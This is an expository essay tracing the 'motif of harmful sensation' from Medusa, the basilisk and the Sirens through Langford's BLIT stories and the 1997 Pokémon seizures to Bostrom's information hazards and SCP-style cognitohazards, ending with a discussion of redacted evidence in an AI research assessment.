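# The motif of harmful sensation: from folklore to cognitohazards and information hazards

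## What the motif is and where folklore files it

In Greek myth, anyone who looked directly at the Gorgon Medusa turned to stone. Perseus killed her by using her reflection in his shield to guide his sword, so he never looked at her face. Many other stories feature a sight, sound or idea that injures whoever takes it in, even though seeing, hearing and thinking are normally harmless. Some writers call this the "motif of harmful sensation". In folklore studies, a motif is a small narrative element that recurs from tale to tale, such as the talking animal or the magic ring. Science fiction writers later used this motif without the magic. David Langford, for example, wrote about pictures that kill by putting into the viewer's mind a thought it cannot process.

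Wikipedia's *Motif of harmful sensation*, in the version that stood in 2007, defined the motif as bodily or mental harm that comes to someone just from having a sensation that ought to be harmless. The examples listed there ranged a good deal more widely than the definition, from the Gorgons to chain letters and nonlethal sound weapons. Three conditions make the idea tight enough to sort cases with:

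- The perception is of an ordinary kind. The victim looks at a face or hears a voice, as people do all day without coming to harm.
- The perceiver is the one harmed.
- The harm comes from the perceiving, and not from physical force or from what anybody later does with what they saw or heard.

The condition about perceiving does the most to narrow the motif. An explosion that deafens people doesn't qualify, because the pressure wave does the damage and would do the same to someone unconscious. A spy who is shot for overhearing a plan doesn't qualify either, because the bullet causes the death. The condition also separates the motif from many of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls information hazards (risks of harm from spreading true information), because in those cases the harm often comes from someone using the information.

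### A name without a source

The name, which folklorists did not coin, was the title of a Wikipedia article that existed by January 2005, when the website Jahsonic reproduced part of the text and linked to it. A first attempt to delete the article, in October 2006, ended without consensus, according to the banner on its discussion page, *Talk:Motif of harmful sensation*. The article came up for deletion again in March 2009. An editor who looked for sources found only pages that had copied Wikipedia, and the article did not survive.

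Copies like Jahsonic's can make the phrase seem better established than it is. A reader who searches for it finds several pages that agree because they all derive from the same unsourced text. The stories themselves are old and well documented, but the decision to treat them as one motif had no source.

### Where the index puts the stories

If folklorists had made that decision, the obvious place to record it would be the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a six-volume catalogue that the American folklorist Stith Thompson published in 1932–1936 and expanded in 1955–1958. It is a standard tool of the field, according to Wikipedia's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*. Thompson gave each motif a letter for its broad subject and a number within that subject. Folkmasa's *Motif List* gives the group headings under all twenty-three letters, and none of them is harmful sensation or anything like it.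 One of the thousands of entries under those headings could still have such a title, but the material is clearly scattered over at least three subjects.

| Entry | Subject | Thompson's wording | Who comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B12.2 | Animals | Basilisk's fatal glance | Whoever the basilisk looks at |
| B12.3 | Animals | Basilisk killed by seeing own image | The basilisk, by looking |
| C300–C399 | Tabu | Looking tabu (C331 covers looking back) | The person who looks |
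| D581 | Magic | Petrification by glance | Varies with the tale |
| D2061.2.1 | Magic | Death-giving glance | Usually the person looked at |
| D2065.2 | Magic | Insanity from seeing strange sight | The person who looks |
| D2065.2.1 | Magic | Magic insanity caused by hearing strange sound | The person who hears |
| D2071 | Magic | Evil Eye | Whoever the eye falls on |

*Motif-index of folk-literature* (Thompson, 1955) sorts motifs by what a story contains. It lists the basilisk, a mythical lizard or serpent that hatches from a cock's egg, among the beasts, near the dragon and the unicorn. It puts forbidden looking under taboo, because the look breaks a rule, and gorgons and evil eyes under magic. The categories don't depend on whether the victim sees or is seen, which is the most important distinction for the motif of harmful sensation.

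The entries that best fit the three conditions have few sources. "Insanity from seeing strange sight" rests on one Danish reference, and its companion about a strange sound rests on one collection from India. Nearby entries include a Jewish tradition in which the sight of a holy person causes blindness and an Irish one in which a murderer kills a man by showing him the caul he was born with. Sounds receive less coverage than sights. Taboos on looking form their own group, as do those on eating, drinking, speaking and touching, but taboos on hearing do not.

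### Sights, gazes, rules and lures

The tales people usually cite for the motif work in four different ways, and the 2007 article conflated them. It even stated one of these confusions as a principle: the sight that harms is the gaze that harms.

The sight of Medusa harms people. Perseus is safe as long as he does not look straight at her, wherever she is looking. Her head remains a weapon after her death, and Athena or Zeus mounts it on a shield. One could argue that the dead eyes still see, but that seems a stretch. The index lists the Gorgon under both "petrification by glance" and "death-giving glance", which suggests that her looking kills, and people do speak of Medusa's gaze. The story meets all three conditions because her victims do something ordinary, they are the ones who suffer, and nothing strikes them.

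Perseus's defence supports this reading. He uses his shield as a mirror, which changes what he sees rather than blocking a force from Medusa. Turning one's head away works for the same reason, though it would be useless against a spear. The mirror is an odd case, since Perseus still sees Medusa in it, but the tale treats seeing a reflection as weaker than direct sight.

The evil eye works in the opposite direction. Thompson glossed it as bewitching by means of a glance, and the person who glances is normally unhurt. In the Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American beliefs listed on Wikipedia, the eye dries up livestock and kills beautiful children, but it also makes porcelain fall and break and paint peel off pictures. The index has a similar case in which a magic glance reduces a tree to ashes. A plate or a tree cannot see the glance, so the victim's perception cannot be what does the harm.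 The evil eye therefore fails two of the conditions, because the sufferer need not perceive anything and the harm behaves like a force sent out from the eye.

The remedies support this. Against the evil eye, the index lists spitting, wearing black, pretending to be of the other sex, and swinging a cat over a child's cradle. None of them keeps the victim from seeing something. Other entries describe covering the dangerous eye itself with seven veils, a bag or a hide. The gaze of the Irish king Balor destroyed whatever it fell on, but his eyelid was so heavy that his bodyguards had to lift it with a ring, and everyone was safe while it stayed down. Shutting his own eyes would not protect a man facing Balor, though it would protect him from Medusa.

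The basilisk belongs on both sides of this line. Thompson writes that its glance "renders powerless or kills", which makes it a harmful gaze like Balor's. In a separate entry, the basilisk dies on seeing its own image, which puts it in the position of Medusa's victims. One could also read the mirror as sending the glance back as a force, and in an Indian evil-eye entry a returned glance does blight the person who first sent it. But Thompson's phrase is "seeing own image", and by that wording the sight kills the basilisk. Mirrors protect Perseus and kill the basilisk, so the tales share no common optics, though in both the outcome depends on who sees what.

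Lot's wife is harder to place. An angel tells the family fleeing Sodom not to look back, but she looks and "became a pillar of salt" (Genesis 19:26, as quoted in Bible Hub's *Nave's Topical Index*). The usual reading is that she was punished for breaking a rule, and folklorists have filed the story that way. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives* lists transformation to a pillar of salt for breaking a taboo as C961.1, and in Thompson's numbering C900–C999 covers punishments. On this reading the story doesn't meet the condition about perceiving, because the harm comes from a god, who could have attached the same penalty to any other act.

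*The Salt That She Became* (2017) offers a rival reading, quoting a footnote by the Bible translator Everett Fox, who takes the verse as an old folklore motif about what happens when humans see God or his actions. On this reading, the sight itself is deadly, and the angel's order is a safety warning rather than a test of obedience. That fits Exodus 33:20, where God tells Moses that no one can see his face and live. It fits less well with Abraham, who looks out over the same plain two verses after the pillar of salt, sees the smoke going up, and comes to no harm. But he looks the next morning, when there may no longer have been any divine action to see, so the text doesn't settle the question. For this story and others like it, it is useful to ask what would have happened if nobody had forbidden the look. Medusa would be dangerous to look at even without a rule against it, whereas Actaeon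 was harmed because Artemis caught him watching her and chose to transform him, not by the sight itself.

The Sirens are a lure. Sailors steer towards their singing and die. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew stop their ears with wax and bind him to the mast with his own ears open. He hears the song, struggles to get free, and sails on unhurt, so the song kills only through what it makes the hearer do. The wax blocks the perception, as turning away from Medusa does, while the rope lets Odysseus hear the song but stops him from acting on it. Being tied up would not have protected Perseus, because seeing Medusa is itself fatal.

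The Sirens' song looks more like temptation than damage, because Odysseus's desire to go to them ends once the ship is out of earshot. A looser definition would include it, since one could fairly say that losing command of yourself is already an injury. The mandrake is a better example of a sound that meets the conditions. In the tradition that Wikipedia retold, the plant shrieks when it comes out of the ground, and the shriek deafens, maddens or kills anyone within earshot, so people had a dog pull it up and die in their place. Loudness might explain the deafness, but it does not explain the madness.

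### Whether an explanation ends the motif

BalthCat, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who had liked the deleted article, drew the boundary differently, saying that the motif needs an extraordinary result, usually a supernatural one. In this view, once someone can explain how a sensation does harm, it is a normal sensation with a bad outcome and no longer fits the motif. BalthCat worried that without this limit the term would become a fancy name for anything that encourages people to hurt themselves, such as a cheeseburger, which tastes good and makes the eater fatter.

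The worry is reasonable, but the cheeseburger is easy to exclude without appealing to the supernatural. People gain weight from eating it, not from tasting it, so perceiving it does no harm.

The claim has more trouble with the word "explicable", which needs a person for whom the thing is explicable. Many people once thought of vision as something the eye actively does, a power that goes out from it to the object. For someone who believed that, a harmful glance was no great mystery, only an ordinary faculty working too strongly. By BalthCat's rule the evil eye would have been a poor candidate for the motif in those centuries and would have become a better one when optics improved, although nobody had changed a word of the tales. That seems the wrong way to classify stories. (BalthCat in fact leaned towards calling the evil eye a curse, which agrees with the sorting above, but for the different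 reason that the magic lies in the eye or its owner.)

BalthCat also weakened the rule by saying that fictional advanced science can count, on Arthur C. Clarke's principle that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. This exception lets a story explain its harmful sight in as much detail as its author likes and still fit the motif. Langford's pictures come with a mechanism, but a person who looks at one is in the same position as a person who looks at Medusa. If a scholar found a lost version of the Perseus myth that explained how the body turns to stone, it would be strange to conclude that Medusa no longer belonged to the motif.

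A weaker claim survives, and it is useful. An explanation often shows that a case never met the conditions in the first place. Asking how the Sirens' victims die, for example, shows that the song only lures them to their deaths. In other cases the harm itself disappears. Legend blames "Gloomy Sunday", a song from 1933, for hundreds of suicides, but BalthCat says it was found responsible for none. If hearing the song had caused those deaths, a good explanation of how it did so would not have made it any less harmful to hear.

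## Stories in which information does the harm, and what real sights and sounds can do

The old tales rarely explain how a sight or sound does its damage, such as what happens inside a person who sees Medusa. Science fiction writers took up the question, and many of them put the danger in the information that a signal or picture carries. SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* traces the idea through several stages. H. P. Lovecraft's monsters still destroy the minds of people who see them, but they are aliens rather than supernatural beings. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent cloud of gas offers its knowledge to scientists, who die of the overload but might have survived a smaller dose. Later writers imagined particular messages that kill because of their content.

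### Harm that depends on understanding

In Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), a transmission called the Destroyer sequence jams communication between the stars. It begins as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and builds up to concepts that destroy any mind intelligent enough to grasp them. Unlike the sight of Medusa, the sequence harms only viewers who can follow the lesson to its end, so anyone who gets lost early on is safe.

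*Macroscope* came out in October 1969, the same month the BBC broadcast the first episode of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*. One sketch in that episode is about a joke so funny that anyone who hears or reads it dies laughing. The British Army decides to use the joke as a weapon. Translators put it into German, each working on only one word for safety, and one who glimpses two words spends several weeks in hospital. Soldiers who don't know German then read the translation aloud on the battlefield, and the German soldiers who hear it die.

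Both armies hear the same sounds, so the sounds can't be what kills. The only relevant difference between the two groups is that one of them knows German. For stories like this one and *Macroscope*, "perceiving" has to include understanding, or the British soldiers would count as having perceived the joke and survived it. (Deadly humour was not new in 1969. Oliver Wendell Holmes published a comic poem about a nearly fatal joke in 1830.)

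The philosopher Christopher Cherniak added a theory of why a thought might be dangerous. In his story "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), a "Riddle" hidden in a mass of data puts people into a coma. Investigators can't separate it from the rest of the data, because anyone who identifies it becomes the next victim. The story's tentative explanation is that the Riddle is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine". A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer, and a Gödel sentence is a statement that a given system of mathematics can't prove. On this theory, the Riddle is an input that no human mind can safely process.

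### How Langford's pictures kill

In "BLIT", a story by the British writer David Langford that the magazine *Interzone* published in 1988, a picture called the Parrot kills anyone who sees it, even if they don't understand it. A terrorist named Robbo stencils it on walls, wearing goggles that break up his view to protect himself. Four of the policemen who catch him die when they look at the stencil. *BLIT (short story)* recounts that the survivors can't prove murder, because anyone who examined the evidence would die too. Cherniak's investigators face the same problem.

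"BLIT" stands for Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, after the fictional scientist who invents it. The word "basilisk" appears in the story only in the secrecy marking on an official document, but it became the usual name for the pictures. The name fits only loosely, since the mythical basilisk kills mostly by looking at people, while the pictures harm people who look at them.

Langford gave the fullest account of the mechanism in a later piece in the form of a newsgroup's list of questions and answers, which *Nature* printed in December 1999. In the 2006 revision of Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, Berryman's reasoning goes roughly like this:

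1. The human mind is a formal, deterministic computing system. It works by fixed rules, so the same input in the same state always gives the same result.
2. By a variant of Gödel's theorem, there are thoughts that such a system is physically or logically unable to think, and these thoughts can crash it.
3. Berryman's technique turns one of these thoughts into a picture.
4. The optic nerves can't help accepting the picture. The thought is in the brain before the viewer can refuse it, and the brain stops.

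It matters that Langford's basilisks are pictures. People read the sentence "this sentence is false" without harm. In Langford's fiction, according to TV Tropes' *Brown Note / Literature*, this is because readers filter a paradox through several levels of understanding, whereas a basilisk image enters directly through the visual cortex. People also recognise faces involuntarily, whereas they can stop reading a proof partway through.

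Robbo has never looked at the Parrot without his goggles, but he has seen its fragments hundreds of times. Alone in a cell, he can't stop his memory from putting them together, and the finished pattern kills him. This makes the Parrot information in a stricter sense than Medusa's face, since it can kill from memory as well as on sight.

Other novelists took up the idea, and Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross mention Langford by name in their fiction. Langford himself wrote the SF Encyclopedia entry that calls the stories "mildly influential". He told Liptak, in *Author Spotlight*, that the critic John Clute had urged him to write it as an equivalent of Wikipedia's deleted article on harmful sensation.

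### The appeal to Gödel

The logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent system S strong enough to do basic arithmetic, one can write a sentence G, in the language of S, that amounts to "S has no proof of G".

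Suppose S proved G. Then S could also prove, by arithmetic, that this proof exists. But "a proof of G exists" is the opposite of G, so S would have proved both and would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore has no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true. More generally, no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove every mathematical truth (Koellner, 2018).

Nothing in this argument breaks. G is an ordinary string of symbols that a computer can store or print. A program that searches every proof in S for a proof of G will never stop. In Langford's *Different Kinds of Darkness*, a sequel from 2000, a maths teacher tells his class that Gödel and Turing found problems that "will crash" any computer and "stop it dead". This is nearly backwards, because the typical sign of an unsolvable problem is a search that never stops, and a person stuck in one can get bored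 and give up.

The crash seems to have come from an analogy. Langford told Liptak that he got the idea from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which compares Gödel's theorem to a record whose vibrations destroy the player that tries to play it. The broken record player stands for a system that can't prove everything. Langford took the breakage, which isn't part of the mathematics, and applied it to the brain.

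Philosophers have more often used Gödel to argue that the mind is stronger than a machine. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, sets out the version that J. R. Lucas proposed in 1961. If a person's mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, there is a Gödel sentence that does not follow from the mathematics she accepts. She can see that the sentence is true by working through Gödel's reasoning, so she accepts it, which is a contradiction. Whether this refutes the machine view is disputed, but the person in the argument learns something from reading her own Gödel sentence rather than being harmed by it.

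If someone read the real Gödel sentence for their own mind, the theorem would imply only that they could not prove it, and people fail to prove things every day without collapsing. A defender of Cherniak's Riddle could fairly reply that nobody has read such a sentence, but that doesn't help much. We don't know the rules that the sentence would have to describe, if the mind has fixed rules at all, and it might be far too long to recognise. People also contradict themselves and reach many of their conclusions by means other than formal rules, which is good reason to doubt that the theorem applies to anyone's thinking as a whole.

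Langford's details fit a flaw in the nervous system better than a limit of logic. Some of his basilisks kill only in mirror image, depending on which half of the victim's brain is dominant, but mirroring makes no difference to a theorem. In "Different Kinds of Darkness", schoolchildren dare each other to stare at a milder picture called the Trembler, and after weeks of practice one of them survives a glimpse of the Parrot. Practice doesn't remove Gödel's limit. Mathematicians can add the unprovable sentence G to the system as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

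In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* (1999), Langford recalled combining Gödel with what he had read about faulty pattern-recognition software, and said that the two "came together in a blaze of implausibility". The software idea is the more plausible of the two. Brains heavily process the poor image that the eye supplies, and some picture might trigger a fault in that processing whether or not logic requires one. In the story, the Trembler gives one boy a fit because he is a borderline epileptic, and something similar happens in real life.

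### Flashing lights and the Pokémon broadcast

In photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or certain patterns set off seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives an often-cited figure of 1 person in 4,000 with the condition. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25. Susceptible people's brains are too easily excited, and a seizure starts when the flashes stimulate enough neurons in the visual cortex.

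On December 16, 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with a burst of coloured flashes. Published descriptions give the same rate, about 12 flashes a second, but different durations and colours. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (2025) describes six seconds of red and blue, while *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* describes four seconds of red and cyan.

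The most commonly cited number of victims is 685. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* gives this as the number of children who had seizures, while news reports generally gave it as the number of children taken to hospital by ambulance, some of whom may have had other symptoms. Of those who went to hospital with seizures, 76% had never had one before. A person can be photosensitive for years without meeting a stimulus strong enough to reveal it, so these first seizures don't mean that the flashes gave healthy brains epilepsy. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* summarises 1998 work in which Takahashi and colleagues concluded that dim, deep-red flicker can expose hidden photosensitivity in healthy young people.

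Reports of illness soon grew to include more than 12,000 children. Radford and Bartholomew (2001), in *Pokémon contagion*, found that photosensitive epilepsy accounted for only a minuscule fraction of these cases. They argued that most of the rest were psychogenic, meaning that anxiety caused the symptoms without any underlying disease. In their account, a relatively small number of real seizures led to dramatic news coverage, which frightened other children into feeling ill. Their best evidence is that accounts of thousands of victims appeared only after the news had spread and the children had been together at school, as Radford points out in *Cartoon Seizures*.

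Rough arithmetic partly supports them. By one estimate, about seven million children were watching. If 1 in 4,000 had photosensitive epilepsy, 1,750 children were at risk, which is enough to account for 685 seizures but not 12,000. However, far more people show an abnormal brain response to flashes in the laboratory. Estimates range from 0.3% to 8%, and even the lowest would mean 21,000 children. These numbers aren't enough to settle the matter, so the argument depends on when the children fell ill. Some news programmes repeated the clip, and a few of the later cases may have been seizures caused by the second showing.

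*Dennō Senshi Porygon* cites a report by Japan's health ministry in which 10.4% of viewers had some kind of symptom. Among seven million children, that would be more than 700,000. This is the broadest count and the hardest to interpret, because it probably includes many ordinary headaches.

The broadcast therefore seems to have harmed people in two ways. The flashes caused seizures in children whether or not they understood what they saw, much as the Parrot kills Robbo's victims. The news made other children ill only because they understood it, which makes them more like the soldiers who know German. Science-Based Medicine's *How to Approach Psychogenic Symptoms* stresses that the second group's illness does not mean the first group's seizures weren't real, since real neurological reactions started the panic.

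Of the medical cases compared here, photosensitive seizures come closest to the motif of harmful sensation. Television light is far too weak to injure anyone by force, and the harm comes from the brain's response to seeing it. But that response depends on an existing susceptibility, whereas Langford's Parrot kills almost anyone. Sitting close to the screen in a dark room also made seizures more likely in 1997, which suggests that sitting farther away in a lit room would be a simpler defence than Robbo's goggles.

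Broadcasters now follow rules that limit flashes that are faster than three a second or cover more than a quarter of the screen. Seizures from television fell in Japan after the rules came in. The rules don't apply to everything that flashes, and the 2025 paper on light-up pens reports two cases in which a pen set off seizures.

### The brown note

TV Tropes groups harmful sights and sounds under the heading "Brown Note", after a supposed tone that makes listeners lose control of their bowels. The tone is usually said to be below about 20 hertz, too low for most people to hear as a note.

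The legend has no clear source. One common explanation is that it came from American space-programme experiments, in which researchers put volunteers in cockpit seats on vibrating tables to test how a rocket launch would affect astronauts. The volunteers suffered nausea, disturbed vision and poor coordination. But the seats shook their bodies directly, which transfers far more energy at these frequencies than air does. An episode of the cartoon *South Park* brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2000.

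In 2005, the television programme *MythBusters* tested whether very low sound could make people lose control of their bowels, using twelve modified concert subwoofers arranged in a ring. The team played sound as low as 5 hertz, reaching about 120 decibels at 9 hertz and up to 153 decibels above 20 hertz. Nobody lost control. A television test on a handful of people can't rule out an effect at other levels or in unusual people, but the physicist Jürgen Altmann also concluded, in a 2001 review of acoustic weapons, that very low sound does not have the drastic effects its reputation suggests.

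A working brown note would still be a poor example of the motif. Like a deafening explosion, it would presumably act on the body directly, in this case by shaking the gut, so it would work even on someone deaf or asleep.

### Pictures and lights designed to change perception

Some experiments have tested Langford's guess about faulty pattern recognition, with much milder results. Image-recognition programs can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that people barely notice. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed that similar changes also pushed people towards the wrong answer when they saw the picture for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people as long as they liked to compare two subtly altered copies of a photograph. Asked which looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the copy altered in that direction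 more often than chance would predict, even when the photograph showed no cat. The effects in both studies were small shifts in forced choices.

Flickering light has a much stronger effect. In research and commercial sessions, people sit with their eyes closed while a lamp flashes between about 5 and 50 times a second. They reliably see moving geometric patterns and colours, and occasionally faces or whole scenes, although the light contains no picture. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* (Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collects safety reports from four laboratories and two companies. The laboratories reported 20 minor events and no seizures among a total of roughly a thousand participants. One company reported nine medically important or otherwise notable events in about 3.8 million sessions, and the other five in more than 400,000.

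We can't infer an ordinary viewer's risk from these numbers, because all six groups screened for epilepsy, many sessions were repeat visits by the same people, and the companies mostly relied on users to report problems. The Pokémon flashes, at 12 a second, fall well within the range these lamps use.

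## Information hazards and cognitohazards compared with the motif

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of spreading it, when the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He was interested mainly in the harm that can follow when people learn something, whereas a flickering lamp can harm people who learn nothing from it.

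Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious, as when someone believes that a cancer-causing drug is safe. Harm from true information is easier to overlook because almost everyone is in favour of truth. Bostrom points out that even a creationist who wants evolution out of schools wants it out because he thinks it is false. The restriction to true information draws attention to a neglected subject. It doesn't imply that false information is harmless, or that a piece of information is dangerous because it is true.

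### How Bostrom sorts the hazards

The paper has two lists, and most risks appear on both. The first gives six "modes" by which information passes from one person to another: data, idea, attention, template, signaling and evocation. The second covers what goes wrong: an enemy or competitor gains an advantage, a norm or market breaks down, people make errors, they lose something they value (such as suspense), a computer system fails, or a new technology does damage. A stolen blueprint for a bomb, for example, is a data hazard on the first list and an enemy hazard on the second.

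A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can come from a general idea even without such details. A trained physicist who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a successful test by another country shows that the attempt is worth making.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best, so experts who publicly worry about one of them help him narrow his search. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

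The danger with all these hazards is usually that somebody will use the information, and the victims may never have heard of it. Evocation hazard is closer to the motif of harmful sensation, because the way content is presented sets off an unwanted state of mind. For example, a vivid description of an event may upset a reader who could have calmly read a dry report of the same facts. Langford's fiction takes this to an extreme, with a paradox that is harmless when described in words but kills people who see it as a picture.

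The most relevant type here is neuropsychological hazard, harm that comes from how human brains are built and that a more ideal mind would not suffer. Bostrom reasons that learning changes the brain's wiring and existing concepts rather than just adding information, and that some of those changes may be for the worse.

### What the paper says about the motif

Under that heading, Bostrom mentions the "motif of harmful sensation" by name and describes it as a recurring idea in literature and mythology, in which a sensation that ought to be harmless injures someone's body or mind. His examples are the Medusa myth and beliefs about the evil eye. He gives photosensitive epilepsy as a real case, with a footnote on the 1997 *Pokémon* broadcast.

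Bostrom cites no source for the name, and his definition closely resembles the one in Wikipedia's article. A 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* already contains the same sentence, and Wikipedia's editors last debated the article that year. He probably took the phrase from Wikipedia or from one of its copies. If so, the phrase now has a scholarly source that is based on an unsourced article.

Neither mythical example fits perfectly. The evil eye can harm a victim who sees nothing, so it does not meet the motif's conditions. Bostrom repeats a confusion already in the Wikipedia article. Medusa fits the motif, but turning to stone is not a quirk of the brain.

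Bostrom makes little other use of fiction, and he mentions neither Langford nor Monty Python. In a footnote, he calls forbidden knowledge a common trope in literature and myth and refers readers to Roger Shattuck's 1996 book on the subject. He presents Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) as a cause of real deaths, because a wave of suicides among young men followed its publication. He classes this as a role model hazard and cites studies that link media reports of suicides to copycat cases.

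Bostrom only alludes to the Sirens, advising that anyone who expects to enter a state that makes dangerous impulses harder to resist should first be "tied to the mast". He puts this under biasing hazard, which separates the Sirens from Medusa, as the tales do.

### The word "cognitohazard"

According to Wiktionary, the word *cognitohazard* probably comes from the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror fiction together. Many of the stories are written as the files of a secret organisation that locks up dangerous objects science can't explain. Wiktionary's earliest quotation is a tweet of 28 April 2011, whose author had started listening to the looping tune at nyan.cat again and couldn't turn it off. The tweet's tags, #memetic, #cognitohazard and #scp, suggest that the word was already familiar to SCP readers. Novelists were using it by 2017.

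SCP Wiki's *Glossary of Terms* separates three words that people often mix up:

- A cognitohazard is dangerous to perceive, through any of the senses. Being told about it has no effect.
- An infohazard takes effect whenever someone refers to it or describes it, so it can reach people who never go near it.
- Something memetic is an idea that spreads from person to person far better than ordinary ideas do, and it may affect whoever picks it up.

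"Memetic" describes how a thing spreads, while "infohazard" and "cognitohazard" describe how it reaches a victim, so the same thing can be both an infohazard and memetic. By these definitions Medusa is a cognitohazard, because nobody turns to stone from reading the myth. The deadly joke is also a cognitohazard, because people can safely be told that it exists. But quoting the joke in full exposes the reader to it, so when the dangerous thing is made of words, there is little difference between describing it and exposing someone to it.

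The site's writers don't always follow the glossary. Wiktionary quotes a 2016 story about a "cognitohazard" that infects anyone who makes "visual, auditory or informational contact" with it, although merely learning about a cognitohazard is supposed to be safe.

Usage is even looser outside fiction. In *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, Ray (2020) proposed keeping "infohazard" for Bostrom's broad concept and using "cognitohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. Ray had first chosen "memetic hazard" for the narrower sense. One reader objected that this term already meant something else, and another that it was already the established term for harm to the knower.

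Ray defines a cognitohazard by what a person knows and the glossary by what a person perceives, so something can fit one definition but not the other. The flashes in the *Pokémon* episode are a cognitohazard by the glossary's definition, but a child could have a seizure from them without learning anything. A film spoiler might count for Ray, since it harms the person who knows it, but Wiktionary's definition requires a sensory signal that directly causes physical effects. Definitions of "infohazard" also differ. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* uses it as shorthand for Bostrom's term and gives the example of a formula for cold fusion in a garage. On the SCP site, that formula would be an infohazard only if it affected people who heard of it.

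Harm to the knower is also a wider category than the motif, because it includes cases where someone else has to do the harm. Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazard" applies to people who become targets because of what they know. For example, a Soviet court condemned two doctors who had refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife, in a trial supposedly about something else. Blackmail depends on the victim's knowledge in a different way, because a threat can't coerce her until she learns of it.

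### Three questions for five cases

The two concepts differ in whether the harm depends on the content being true, whether the victim has to understand the content, and whether the person who perceives it is the one harmed.

| Case | Must the content be true? | Must the victim understand it? | Is the person harmed the one who perceives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa's face | No, a face makes no claim | No | Yes |
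| A Langford image | No, the picture makes no claim | No | Yes |
| The deadly joke | No, a joke can be pure invention | Yes | Yes |
| A flashing cartoon | No, the flashes make no claim | No | Yes |
| Weapon-making instructions | Yes, or the weapon won't work | No, but the builder must | Usually not |

Weapon-making instructions are a standard information hazard but fall outside the motif, because reading them does not harm the reader, and the people killed by the weapon may never have seen them. The deadly joke fits the motif if understanding counts as part of perceiving, but it need not be an information hazard, since it need not contain any true information.

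The flashing cartoon is a less clear case. Bostrom's examples here are broader than his definition, because he treats photosensitive epilepsy as an example of an information hazard, yet a flicker is neither true nor false. The viewer may learn the truth that the screen is flashing, but that knowledge doesn't cause the seizure, and the same viewer could get it safely from a newspaper.

If we follow the examples and count any signal that isn't false, Medusa, the Langford image and probably the joke become information hazards too. Information hazards still don't cover the whole motif, because false content can also hurt the person who takes it in. A made-up report of an epidemic could frighten listeners into feeling ill just as well as an accurate one. Such a report would fit the motif, but Bostrom explicitly excludes false information.

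The motif and information hazards overlap, even on a strict reading of the definition, though neither contains the other. If Radford and Bartholomew are right, truthful news of the *Pokémon* seizures harmed many of the children who heard and understood it, so the news is an example of both.

A warning helps people with photosensitive epilepsy because they are the ones at risk and they can look away. Avoiding the instructions for building a weapon does not protect its possible victims. Protecting them requires keeping the instructions from anyone who might build it, and labeling the instructions "dangerous" might only help a builder find them.

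### Evidence withheld from competitors

In a recent case from AI research, a company withheld information because of what others might do with it. The AI company Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to extensive non-public data for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other AI companies move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

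Reading the evidence did not harm METR's staff. The concern is that a competitor would use it, so the case resembles the weapon-making instructions rather than Medusa. In Bostrom's scheme, it could be an intellectual property hazard, in which a firm loses its advantage because a rival gets hold of its methods. It could also be a development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new dangers regardless of who is ahead. Anthropic's explanation fits both, because the company would lose its lead to faster rivals, and if rapid progress in AI is dangerous, those rivals would also make everyone less safe.

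### The secrecy objection

The main objection to the concept of an information hazard is that it gives people a respectable reason to keep secrets. Someone who calls information too dangerous to publish may be protecting the public, or they may be protecting a business, a reputation or a weak argument. People who can't see the information can't easily tell which.

Bostrom raises this problem himself, writing that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness", which argues that people who work with secrets get status and power from their access, and so have personal reasons to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought openness would even make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime.

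*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly complains that the public got the METR assessment's verdict without the evidence. It also compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 risk report by Anthropic. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure might plausibly be above two. Disclosing that uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a better model.

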